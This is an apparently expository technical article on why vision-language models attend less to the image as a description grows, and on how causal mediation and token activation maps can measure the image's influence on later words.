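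Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, plotted the share against the number of tokens instead. They had LLaVA-1.5 write 3,000 captions for photographs from the DOCCI collection, and also found a sharp fall. In the examples they inspected, attention began on the main objects and later drifted towards a few image tokens that received high weights whatever the model was writing about.

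Attention weights are a weak measure of influence, because the model mixes information between positions as it passes through the layers. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, therefore used relevance maps, which weight attention by its gradients and follow each input token's contribution through the whole network. InstructBLIP described images from AMBER, a benchmark with lists of the objects that are and are not in each picture. For every object word, they divided the relevance of the image tokens by the relevance of all tokens:

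$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} R_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{all tokens}} R_j}$$

This ratio also declined as the descriptions grew, so raw attention is not the only measure that falls. Late filler words cannot explain the decline, because the curve includes only object words. But the ratio is still a share of a total that includes more text as the description grows.

### What softmax does as text accumulates

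A head first gives each position a score $s$ for how well it matches the current step. It then converts the scores to attention weights with a softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_j}}$$

Call $e^s$ a token's raw weight. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens. Suppose that each of them has a raw weight of 1 and each text token has a raw weight of 5:

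| Text tokens | Total raw weight of the image | Total raw weight of the text | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 576 | 250 | 70% |
| 250 | 576 | 1,250 | 32% |

The image's share falls by more than half, although no image token has lost any raw weight. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for the decline they measured.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, turn the same idea into a limit on the share after $t$ text tokens:

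$$\text{image share} \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest total raw weight that the image tokens can have, and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the average raw weight of a text token. Once the text is long, doubling its length roughly halves the limit. The actual share can still rise or fall, as long as it stays under the limit. The halving also depends on the model continuing to attend to earlier text. If the model gave little weight to most of what it had written, $\mu$ would be close to zero and the limit would hardly fall as the text grew.

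*Qwen Look Again* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler derivation, which assumes that every token contributes about equally. With equal weights, 576 image tokens would hold 92% of the attention after 50 text tokens and 70% after 250, a fall of only a quarter. Jung and colleagues object to such explanations. They argue that the growing number of text tokens can't be the only cause of the sharp fall in attribution to the image, because image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens in their captions. This is a good argument against equal weights, but it doesn't apply to the example in the table, because there each text token counts five times as much as an image token.

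Token counts alone are a poor predictor of the image's share of attention. InstructBLIP condenses a picture into 32 tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576. Yet Yang and colleagues found that InstructBLIP's image tokens received 59.1% of the attention in the earlier half of a description and 53.3% in the later half, compared with 11.1% and 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5's. The two models wrote descriptions of similar length (92 and 84 words on average), so if only the counts mattered, InstructBLIP's image should have had the smaller share and lost it faster.

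Huang and colleagues also measured the ratio of the text's total raw weight to the image's. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe COCO photographs for a blind painter, down to every brushstroke and dust mote, and to keep writing until it reached the token limit. The ratio grew linearly at first, as expected if each new token adds about the same weight. It then levelled off at nearly 100, which leaves the image about 1% of the attention.

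They see this plateau as a trap in which text permanently outweighs the picture. If the ratio stays at 100 while the text keeps growing, the average text token must be losing weight relative to the image, so the arithmetic of a fixed weight per token describes only the earlier stage. The prompt is also extreme, and a model that has run out of things to describe may start to repeat itself or invent details, so ordinary descriptions may never reach such a ratio.

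### Dilution, neglect or reuse

The softmax explains how the image's share can fall, but not whether the description gets worse as a result. A share of 32% could still be enough to identify the colour of a collar, in which case the falling curve would reflect only dilution.

Fazli and colleagues interpret the falling curve to mean that the model relies less and less on the image and more on what usually comes next in texts of this kind.

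The model may also rely less on the image because its earlier text already describes what the image shows. When it generates the second "dog" in the example, the first sentence has already identified the animal. Osaka and colleagues cite similar evidence from conversations, where a later answer could draw on the stored text if an earlier reply had stated the fact, but still required the image if none had.

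These three readings can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose the description continues, "The dog has a grey muzzle. A lamp stands behind it", but there is no lamp in the photograph. At each of the words below, the image's share might be 32%. What separates them is how they respond when someone hides the dog:

| Word | Where it comes from | Dog hidden, text fixed | Dog hidden, text rewritten |
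|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | the picture, despite dilution | becomes less probable | probably disappears |
| "lamp" | expectations about living rooms | hardly changes | may well stay |
| second "dog" | the picture, through the first sentence | hardly changes | disappears |

An average over late words can't show which of these kinds it contains. One description can easily contain all three, and dilution may itself cause the neglect of some details.

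In *v1*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied TVC-7B, a model trained for visual reasoning, as it wrote short phrases to identify one marked region of a photograph. As in the other studies, total attention to the image fell. They also divided the average attention on patches inside the region by the average over all image patches, a ratio that competition from text should not affect. In the middle and late layers, this ratio fell to about 0.8 by halfway through the text, so the region was getting less attention per patch than the image as a whole.

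Within any one head, additional text shrinks the weights of all image tokens by the same factor and leaves this ratio unchanged, so dilution alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Chung and colleagues call the drop a decay of visual grounding, which is close to the neglect reading. But some of it may be appropriate, because the model has to use parts of the image outside the marked region for a phrase like "the man to the left of the tree".

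The evidence for neglect would be stronger if models made fewer mistakes when they drew more on the image. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the stored vectors of neighbouring text tokens, so that less text competed with the image. Where the models had invented an object, the image's share rose from 17.8% to 24.0%, and the probability of the invented word fell by 66%. Their full method, which combines the merged and the original computation, kept 87.9% of the correct object words and reduced the proportion of invented objects from 10.1% to 8.0%. However, merging also blurs the earlier words, which may have suggested the invented object, so the improvement could come from the weaker text as much as from the stronger image.

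More attention to the image does not always help. Jung and colleagues examined an earlier method that increases attention to all image tokens throughout a caption. It made LLaVA-1.5 attend to nearly the same places at every step, and the captions left out more of the objects in the picture. When Chu and colleagues asked models to look at the image again, the models wrote a passage of reflection, but their attention to the image tokens did not rise and they did not invent fewer objects.

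### Peaks that an average hides

All of these curves average over many kinds of words. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) instead groups tokens by their role in the answer. In its main test, the model gets an arithmetic puzzle, given only in text, and an unrelated photograph of a fruit that the text doesn't identify. The model must reply with one sentence that begins "The fruit in the image is" and a second that gives the solution to the puzzle.

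They first subtracted the average attention that each part of the input receives. Raw values can mislead. In one example, the first marker token in the input received about 30% of the attention, yet blocking access to it did no harm. After this correction, attention to the image was low or moderate during "The fruit in the image is", peaked at the fruit's name, and fell for the arithmetic. When they reversed the order of the tasks, the peak moved to the end of the answer, where the fruit was now named. With two questions about one chart, attention to the image rose twice, once for each answer. Attention to the text already written increased throughout.

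Blocking the image confirmed that the peaks matter. When LLaVA-OneVision 7B could not use the image while writing the fruit's name, its accuracy dropped from 64.9% to 15.0%. Blocking the image only during the words leading up to the name did not reduce accuracy. The growing attention to earlier text also matters, since the models got stuck repeating phrases such as "the fruit the fruit" when they could not use that text.

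Averaging over positions can turn such peaks into a smooth decline. Suppose the image gets 40% of the attention at words for visible things and 10% at all other words. If half the words in the opening sentence name visible things, the average there is 25%. In a closing sentence about the mood of the scene, only one word in ten may name a visible thing, which makes the average 13%. The curve falls by almost half, although attention to the image at words for visible things is still 40%. This pattern is plausible for LLaVA-1.5. Jung and colleagues print a caption of a skier that ends with the remark that the skier "adds a sense of adventure and excitement to the image". Averaging over hundreds of captions smooths the curve further, because the peaks fall at different points in each caption.

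The measurements by Yang and colleagues show these peaks faintly. Across the eight models, the image's share averaged 20.0% at correct object words, against 13.8% over all tokens in the later half of the descriptions. Most of the low values in the curve must therefore come from other kinds of words. However, a changing mix of words doesn't fully explain the fall, because the relevance curve of Fazli and colleagues falls even though it includes only object words.

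Gupta and colleagues also found a clear case of a model neglecting the image, without relying on a fall in attribution. They showed models a photograph with a caption that got a spatial relation wrong, such as which way a zebra was facing, and asked for the relation in the image and then the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision 7B gave most of its attention to the text even when it was stating what the image showed, and it got both parts right only 21.3% of the time. Increasing attention to the image at the first word of the relation in the image, and to the caption at the first word of the one in the caption, raised this to 49.8%. Increasing attention to the image throughout the answer lowered it to 8.6%.

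So low attention to the image is a problem when a word depends on the image, but is often harmless otherwise. However, the fruit answers had a fixed form and at most 25 tokens, so they don't show how high the peaks remain after several hundred words of free description.

### Invented words near the end

The most common argument that models neglect the image is that hallucinations, words for things that are not in the picture, tend to appear late. In one example from Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene that contained vehicles but no people. It mentioned people and a handbag in the later half of the text, where the image's share had fallen to 6.2%. In all eight models, invented objects appeared later than correct ones in the same description, by 4.8 to 21.8 percent of its length. The image's share was also slightly lower at the invented words, at 17.8% against 20.0%. Fazli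 and colleagues found the same two differences with relevance maps, and InstructBLIP's confidence was also lower at the invented words.

A word isn't likely to be wrong just because it comes late in a description. On average, 58% of the invented objects were in the second half of the descriptions, but only 10.1% of all object mentions were inventions. Even if only a quarter of the object mentions came in the second half, about 77% of those would still be correct. In LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, most of the inventions came in the first half. The difference in attention isn't a reliable warning sign either, because a gap of 2.2 percentage points between averages is too small to identify individual errors. In every model, the image also got more attention at invented object words than at the average late token.

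Position may not be the cause. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 500 COCO photographs. Hallucinations began earlier when the prompt included two sentences about the picture and asked for other details, and earlier still when more sentences were added. Dilution could also explain this result, since a longer prompt adds text that competes with the image. But cropping the photograph to the central third of its area had the same effect without adding any text.

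Their explanation is that a model asked for a full description keeps writing after it has covered the objects it recognises easily. A cropped photograph contains fewer of these objects, and a prompt that already describes some leaves fewer to mention, so in both cases the model starts guessing earlier. In an ordinary description, the harder objects and the guesses come late. But a small object that the model describes correctly in its last sentence may have just as much support in the picture as a dog it mentions in the first.

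Zheng and colleagues also used five different prompts to request descriptions of each picture. On average, about 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one of the five answers, and the rest recurred under other prompts. Many of these objects seemed closely tied to the scene. This complicates the idea that models neglect the image, because a picture of a street can lead a model to mention a handbag that isn't there, while a different picture might not.

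## Does the image still matter once its direct attribution has faded?

Hiding the dog in the photograph while keeping the text hardly lowers the probability of the second "dog" in the example description. But if the photograph had shown an empty sofa, the model would probably not have mentioned a dog at all. These are two different experiments. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how a cause works through intermediate steps, has a name and a formula for the effect each one measures. Here the image is the cause, the text already written is the intermediate step, or mediator, and a later word is the outcome.

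### Direct, indirect and total effects

Write $I$ for the photograph and $\tilde I$ for a copy with a grey rectangle over the dog. To keep the arithmetic short, let the mediator $m$ have only two values, depending on whether the first sentence says "dog". $Y$ is the event that the second sentence says "dog". Here is a new set of invented probabilities:

| | With the photograph | With the dog hidden |
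|---|---|---|
| First sentence says "dog" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second "dog", if the first sentence says "dog" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Second "dog", if the first sentence does not | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when the experimenter sets the text by hand and changes only the image:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = P(Y \mid I, m) - P(Y \mid \tilde I, m)$$

With "dog" held in the text, this is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. Without "dog" in the text, it is 0.08.

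The total effect lets the first sentence change along with the image:

$$\text{TE} = \sum_m P(Y \mid I, m)\,P(m \mid I) - \sum_m P(Y \mid \tilde I, m)\,P(m \mid \tilde I)$$

With the photograph, the second sentence contains "dog" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. With the dog hidden, the probability is 0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.066. The total effect is therefore about 0.80, forty times the direct effect when "dog" is kept in the text.

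To divide the total into two parts, one can change the image and the text in turn. The natural direct effect hides the dog but keeps the first sentence as the model would have written it from the original photograph. The natural indirect effect then leaves the dog hidden and switches the first sentence to what the model would have written from the masked copy:

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_m \left[P(Y \mid I, m) - P(Y \mid \tilde I, m)\right] P(m \mid I)$$

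$$\text{NIE} = \sum_m P(Y \mid \tilde I, m) \left[P(m \mid I) - P(m \mid \tilde I)\right]$$

The direct part is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.026, and the indirect part is 0.774. About 97% of the image's effect on the second "dog" passes through the first sentence.

The order of the two changes affects the split between the direct and indirect effects, but not their total. Changing the text first and the image second gives a direct effect of 0.077 and an indirect effect of 0.723, because the image matters more to the second sentence when the first doesn't mention a dog. So a figure for the direct effect means little unless one knows which text the experimenter held fixed.

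Fixed-text scoring of a late word measures only the controlled direct effect for the text the model actually wrote. A heatmap for the second "dog" distributes a difference of just 0.02 over the whole picture, even if its colours are vivid. Scoring the whole text also counts the image's effect on the first mention. On a log scale, the first "dog" contributes ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and the second contributes ln(0.95/0.93) = 0.02, so a map for the sum shows the dog clearly.

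That sum is not the image's total effect on the second "dog". It counts the image's effect on every earlier word, including words like "red" that have little effect on whether the next sentence mentions a dog. It also doesn't measure how strongly the second "dog" depends on the first, because it only adds up the image's direct effects on each word.

### What "holding the text fixed" assumes

In a study of people, dividing an effect this way requires assumptions that are hard to check. A hidden factor may influence both the mediator and the outcome, and nobody can observe a person who received one treatment but has the mediator value that another would have produced. With a language model, an experimenter can create that combination by pairing a sentence written from the original photograph with the masked copy.

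Some assumptions remain, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* for a similar experiment on conversations about images. The intervention must be well defined, separate runs must not influence each other, paired runs must start from the same state, and the intervention must not change the later text. They guarantee the last condition by fixing the words, so they limit their claims to the fixed conversation. Measuring a total effect means dropping that condition and letting the later text change.

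The two-valued mediator in the example may not satisfy the first assumption. "A brown dog lies on a red sofa" and "A toy dog lies on a red sofa" both contain "dog", but they may lead to different second sentences. It is safer to treat the complete earlier text as the mediator and average over many sampled texts.

Two studies can both hold the earlier text fixed and still measure different things, because that text exists inside the model both as words and as vectors computed from them. The model stores these vectors in a key-value cache and reuses them at each later step. The vector at "dog" may contain details that the word doesn't express, such as the breed. If an experimenter feeds the same words through the model again with a masked image, the vectors change too, and whatever they carried counts as a direct effect of the image. If the experimenter instead keeps the cache and only cuts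 off access to the image tokens, the same content remains and counts as an indirect effect.

### Removing the image partway through an answer

*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the stricter version. The researchers gave QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model, problems from MathVista, a collection of mathematical questions about images, after excluding the 30.9% that the model could answer without the image. They cut the reasoning off at one of eight points, emptied the cache and had the model finish from the text alone. Removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

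Because the cache was empty, the model must have got whatever it still needed from the picture through the text alone. Sun and colleagues interpret the small loss as forgetting and say the model relies too much on its own text. But the loss would also be small if the text had already recorded the details the model needed. If the first half of a solution states that one side is 5 and an angle is 30 degrees, the rest may be pure calculation.

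Sammani and Deligiannis tested the more lenient version in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. They deleted the image tokens from the cache of eight models after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens, but kept the vectors of the prompt and the earlier text. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Removed at 50 | at 100 | at 200 | at 300 |
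|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics) | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions) | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

The losses are large when the image is removed early and shrink when it is removed later. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that models can usually do without the image after about 200 tokens. The later columns are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because many answers had ended before the image was removed. On HallusionBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's answers averaged only 109 tokens, so removing the image at token 200 usually had no effect. The first column is more informative because at least half of the 8B model's HallusionBench answers were still being generated when the image was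 removed at token 50, and accuracy did not fall.

Larger models don't necessarily become independent of the image sooner. On LogicVista, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score fell from 51.6% to 27.9% when the image was removed at token 50, and was still four points lower when it was removed at token 300.

A late look at the image may still be useful, even though removing the image late does little harm. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that models reasoned better when the image appeared again at four points during the reasoning. This is compatible with the removal results. In a model with causal attention, the original image tokens can't draw on anything that comes after them, but a second copy can draw on the question and the reasoning so far, so it may provide information that the first did not.

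All of these tests use questions with one correct answer, which usually need only a few facts from the picture, whereas a description keeps moving to new objects. If someone removed the image after "A brown dog lies on a red sofa", the model could probably still write "dog" again, but it would have to get the colour of the collar from the stored vectors or guess it. No published study seems to have removed the image at different points in a long free-form description, so the 200-token figure should not be applied to such descriptions.

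### Facts that the text states and facts that it omits

If earlier text can replace the image, it should do so only for facts it contains. Osaka and colleagues tested this with artificial scenes of coloured shapes. The first question was which quarter of the picture contained a unique object, such as the only yellow star, and the second was how many objects of some colour that quarter contained. The experimenters wrote the first reply themselves, then blocked attention from the model's second answer to the image tokens while keeping all stored vectors.

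Blocking the image reduced accuracy when the first reply named only the correct quarter, but made almost no difference when the reply also listed the objects there by colour and shape. Accuracy still fell when a list of the same length, 95 tokens, gave the shapes but not the colours. So the model could manage without the image because the text contained the right facts, not because it was longer.

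They then looked at text that the model wrote itself. For each answer, they blocked the image either just before the model named the first relevant colour or just after it had stated everything it needed for the count. Blocking the image beforehand lowered accuracy, but blocking it afterwards had no visible effect on average.

A drop in accuracy could simply mean that blocking attention disrupts the model. To rule this out, Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored image vectors with those from a second picture, in which some objects had different colours, changing the correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the second picture's count when the swap was made before the model had stated the colours, but not when it was made afterwards. This is good evidence that the image's direct effect fades once the relevant facts are in the text.

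This doesn't prove that writing the facts down causes the image's direct attribution to fade, because the second intervention also comes later, when the model's number may already be determined. Osaka and colleagues leave this question open, and they ran this part of the study with only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on artificial scenes.

Their replay experiment shows that the stored vectors matter as well as the words. They took the first 64 tokens of an answer and fed them back to the model twice, once letting the second question draw on the image and once preventing it. The model then either kept access to the image for the rest of its answer or lost it:

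| Opening written when the question | Question during replay | Accuracy with the image kept | Accuracy with the image blocked after 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| could draw on the image | can draw on it | 87% | 81% |
| could draw on the image | cannot | 80% | 66% |
| could not | can draw on it | 83% | 67% |
| could not | cannot | 69% | 33% |

In the first two rows, the model has the same 64 tokens available, but losing the image causes a drop of 6 points in one and 14 in the other. In the last two rows, the drops are 16 and 36 points. The difference must come from what the model computed while processing the question and the opening, although the experiment doesn't show which vectors were responsible.

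Chen, Chen and colleagues used real photographs and longer conversations. In their introductory example, a picture shows a red mug and a clock. The first question is about the table, so the reply mentions the mug but not the clock. If a system then discards the image tokens for the clock, it has no source for answering a later question about the time.

To test whether image and text can replace each other, they removed the image's stored vectors, those of the assistant's earlier replies, or both. Let $L$ be the average negative log-probability of a reference answer, so that a higher value is worse, and let $V$ and $A$ be the two sets of vectors:

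$$\text{interaction} = L(\text{neither}) - L(\text{no } V) - L(\text{no } A) + L(\text{both})$$

Here "neither" and "both" refer to the sets the model still has. Suppose $L$ is 0.5 with both, 0.6 without the image, 0.7 without the replies, and 2.0 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Removing one source does little harm as long as the other remains, so anyone who removed only the image would badly underestimate how much the answer depends on visual content.

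A positive value doesn't show which fact the two sources share, so Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested individual facts. The stored text could replace the image for facts that the assistant had stated, but not reliably for those it hadn't. They also found that later turns can depend on the image more than early ones. In VisDial, a collection of ten-turn conversations, they kept only the one-eighth of image tokens that received the most attention during the first question. This raised $L$ by 0.008 at the first turn and by 0.289 at the tenth. The last sentence of a description is like a later turn if it introduces a new object.

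A complementary test would change one earlier noun and keep the image the same. In the table for the second "dog", removing "dog" from the first sentence lowers the later word's probability from 0.95 to 0.10. Replacing "dog" with "cat" would be a harder test, because the text would then contradict the image and the second sentence would show which one the model follows. No study of image descriptions seems to have tried this replacement. The lists with and without colours come closest, but they only test the effect of leaving a fact out, not of replacing it with a false one.

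### Visual content inside the prompt

The prompt text can carry visual content before the assistant writes anything. In most of these models the prompt comes after the image, so the vectors for "Describe this image" can take in information from the image tokens, such as something about the dog and the sofa, as they pass through the layers.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, studied this in LLaVA-1.5 with two sets of visual questions. They multiplied attention weights by their gradients to estimate how much information passes between groups of tokens. In the first three layers, the flow from the image to the question was much stronger than the flow among the image tokens. In layers 8 to 16, it was the other way round.

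They then blocked the question from drawing on the image in a few layers at a time. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's predictions greatly, while doing it in the last five changed them much less. As a control, they blocked randomly chosen tokens from drawing on the image, which had only a minor effect. Much of the visual information therefore seems to enter the question's vectors in the early layers.

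By the same gradient-based measure, an average image token was only 0.03% as important as an average question token. This understates the image's influence, because part of the question tokens' importance comes from visual content they copied from the image, and a method that treats the prompt as an independent source will credit that content to the prompt. Attention weights can overstate the image's influence. In tests on LLaVA models, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found many image tokens that received high attention but did not matter for the transfer of information to the text.

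The best evidence on descriptions comes from *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024), which tested InternVL2-76B on describing 80 COCO photographs. The prompt tokens made up less than 5% of all tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the description tokens. When the researchers blocked the description tokens from attending to the image tokens in every layer, so that visual content could reach the description only through the prompt, the model still named prominent objects and got some basic spatial relations right. When they instead blocked the prompt tokens from attending to the image tokens, the model no longer produced a meaningful description, even though the description tokens could still attend to every image token.

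The complete failure in the second test is surprising and may partly reflect damage caused by the block. Training never includes prompts cut off from their images, so the block may disrupt more than the flow of visual content. The first result is more convincing because a model that still describes the right objects must be getting the information from somewhere.

The prompt's vectors don't contain everything in the image. Kaduri and colleagues found that words for particular objects and attributes attended strongly to the matching parts of the image, and they conclude that the model takes fine details directly from the image tokens. A word like "blue" for a small collar may therefore show more direct attribution than "dog", even if "blue" comes later. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge et al., 2026) reports a comparable division in an image generator, where the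 prompt's vectors carried a reference picture's colours and style but not a person's exact identity.

Whether the model needs to return to the image also depends on the form of the answer. On TallyQA, which asks how many of some object a photograph contains, Osaka and colleagues found that a model giving only a number needed the image while processing the question but not while answering. When the model reasoned step by step before giving the number, blocking the image during the answer lowered accuracy.

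The model copies image information into the text positions across layers as well as across words, so by the final layers those positions already contain most of what it needs from the image. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image tokens from the last five of Qwen3-VL-4B's 36 layers throughout the answer, its score on WeMath fell only from 68.9% to 68.3%. Removing them from the last ten layers lowered it to 64.4%, and from the last fifteen to 46.8%.

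### Should the wording stay fixed?

Changing the image to test an attribution also changes what the model would write. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the TAM maps used earlier as a baseline, argue that this rules out such tests. A classifier still gives a score for the same class when part of a picture is removed, but an assistant may drop the word being tested or write it after a different sentence, so they say that comparing its score before and after makes no sense. They also object to the amount of computation, which they estimate as the number of tokens multiplied by the number of tests per region. They therefore judge maps by how well the maps overlap with the outlines of the objects named.

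The argument is sound when the description is regenerated and the target is a single word. It doesn't apply to fixed-text scoring, which RISE, EAGLE and the mask search of Xing and colleagues all use, because every original word keeps its position. The objection about compute also fails, since one run of the model on a masked image gives the probabilities of all the original tokens. Overlap with outlines only measures whether a map looks right, so it can't show whether the model used the region.

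Fixed-text scoring has a different weakness. In the example, the model would write a first sentence about a dog only 5% of the time if the dog were hidden, but the test pairs that sentence with the masked picture and scores the text that follows. The resulting 0.93 shows how strongly the model follows its text when text and picture disagree, which may rarely happen. A model that relies more on text will show a smaller direct effect of the image, even if it relied on the picture just as much when it wrote the first sentence.

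Regeneration avoids such artificial combinations and captures the total effect, but it requires a way to match the new text to the old. A description of the masked picture may have three sentences instead of two, mention the sofa first, and call it a couch. It may contain no word that corresponds to the second "dog".

Goldshmidt's PixelSHAP compares the meaning of whole answers instead of matching individual words, but the comparison is not very specific. In tests on GPT-4o, hiding the object that PixelSHAP ranked highest lowered the similarity between answers by 27.6 points. A baseline that always hid the largest object lowered it by 23.7 points, although that was the right object for the question less than a quarter of the time. A large change in the text is therefore weak evidence that the hidden object mattered to a particular statement.

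Kaduri and colleagues compare objects instead. A separate language model lists the objects in both descriptions and matches them despite differences in wording. Suppose the original mentions a dog, a sofa, a collar and a window, and the new text mentions a dog, a couch and a lamp. Two objects match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and the F1 score, which combines them, is 0.57. People agreed with the model 95% of the time about whether an object was present. But F1 averaged only about 0.8 even when the intervention had almost no effect, mainly because it is often unclear what counts as the same object. The score of 0.4 for descriptions that relied on the prompt's vectors is therefore about half the highest score we can realistically expect.

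A simpler approach is to check for one object at a time. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaces the image tokens at an object's position with an average token, has the model describe the picture again, and counts how many of the objects it had identified correctly are now missing or wrong. This can test whether the model still mentions a dog, but it can't test the second "dog" in a description separately from the first, because it ignores where words appear.

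The total effect on a later mention could be measured by sampling many descriptions of each picture and counting how often the second sentence mentions a dog. With the invented probabilities and 100 descriptions of each picture, the estimate of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to detect a large total effect, but not to detect a direct effect of 0.02. Fixed-text scoring can detect the small effect without sampling because it uses the model's probabilities directly.

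Regeneration also needs a control for changes unrelated to the image. If two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph have a similarity of 0.85, a similarity of 0.83 after masking means very little. Always choosing the most probable token does not completely solve this. Osaka and colleagues found that technical settings, such as how many inputs the model processed at once, changed some of these supposedly fixed outputs. The measured drop from blocking the image on one set of questions was 24 points with one setting and 28 with the other. They therefore compared results only within the same run.

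### When the earlier text is wrong

A large indirect effect shows that a word depends on the image, but the word may still be wrong. Suppose the model mistakes a dark cushion on the sofa for a cat and writes, "A black cat sleeps beside the dog. The cat is curled up." Hiding the cushion lowers the probability of the first "cat" from 0.6 to 0.02, and without the first, the second rarely appears. The image therefore has a strong total effect on the second "cat", even though it shows no cat.

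The direct effect can even have the opposite sign. If the cushion's square corners count slightly against a cat, hiding them while keeping the text fixed might raise the probability of the second "cat" from 0.90 to 0.92. A map for that word would correctly mark the cushion as evidence against it, even though the cushion is why the description mentions a cat at all.

*Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) shows a real error of this kind in a conversation with LLaVA-1.5. A method called FastV had discarded many of the image tokens during the first turn, and later turns reused the rest. The model swapped the text of two street signs, reading the large one as "No Standing Anytime" and the small one as "One Way", and repeated the mistake in the next turn.

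The paper attributes the error to the reduced set of image tokens, which stayed the same throughout the conversation. But the model's first answer, which stated the same error in words, was presumably still in the conversation too. Correcting that answer by hand without changing the image tokens would show which of the two was responsible. If the model then read the signs correctly, the error must have come through the text.

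## Should evidence for earlier words be subtracted from a later word's map?

If later words draw on earlier ones, a later word's map may include evidence for the earlier words. In Li and colleagues' main example, Qwen2-VL-2B wrote a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork, and the ordinary map for "fork" also highlighted parts of the plate. They regard this as interference from the context, meaning the prompt and the earlier part of the answer, and built Token Activation Map (TAM) to subtract it.

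### From the raw map to the refined map

To compute a word's logit, the model multiplies the last layer's vector at the current text position by a set of classifier weights for that word. TAM applies the same weights to the last layer's vectors at the image positions and sets negative results to zero:

$$A_{\text{fork}}(j) = \max\left(0,\ \mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{fork}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the vector at patch $j$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{fork}}$ holds the classifier weights for "fork". The result is the raw map. TAM also computes a raw map for every context token, which takes almost no extra computation because it reuses the same patch vectors.

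It then averages the context maps, giving more weight to tokens that are more relevant to "fork". The relevance $r_k$ of context token $k$ is the score that the weights for "fork" produce at that token's own vector. Finally, TAM finds the scale $s$ that brings the averaged map $E$ as close as possible to the raw map (in the least-squares sense), and subtracts:

$$E(j) = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k(j)}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_j A_{\text{fork}}(j)\,E(j)}{\sum_j E(j)^2}, \qquad \text{difference}(j) = A_{\text{fork}}(j) - s\,E(j)$$

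Suppose a picture has three regions, and that "plate" is three times as relevant to "fork" as "white" is:

| Region | Raw "plate" | Raw "white" | Weighted average | Raw "fork" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| fork | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scale $s$ is (5 × 6 + 5 × 2) / (6² + 2²) = 1. TAM sets negative differences to zero, so the plate disappears and the fork becomes the brightest region. Doubling every value in the averaged map would halve $s$ and leave the result unchanged, so only its pattern matters.

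TAM exempts only context tokens identical to the word under study. It sets their relevance to zero, so the first "dog" in a description doesn't cancel the second.

The last step removes isolated bright specks. A rank Gaussian filter sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, with the most weight on the middle value. The weights spread out more when the values vary more. For the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the filter gives about 1.1 if its weights sum to one, while a plain average gives 1.8, because the filter puts little weight on the 9.

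### What causal attention implies

The formula for a word's raw map uses only the patch vectors and a fixed set of weights. It contains no vector from a text position, so earlier words could affect the map only by changing the patch vectors. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical explanation of the interference, which doesn't fit this formula. According to the paper, if a caption names a horse and then its rider, the raw map for "rider" spreads onto the horse partly because the model's internal vector for "rider" still carries information about the horse.

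Causal attention prevents words in the answer from changing the image's patch vectors, because the answer comes after the image and no position can attend to later ones in any layer. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) expresses this rule as an attention score of minus infinity for every later position, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

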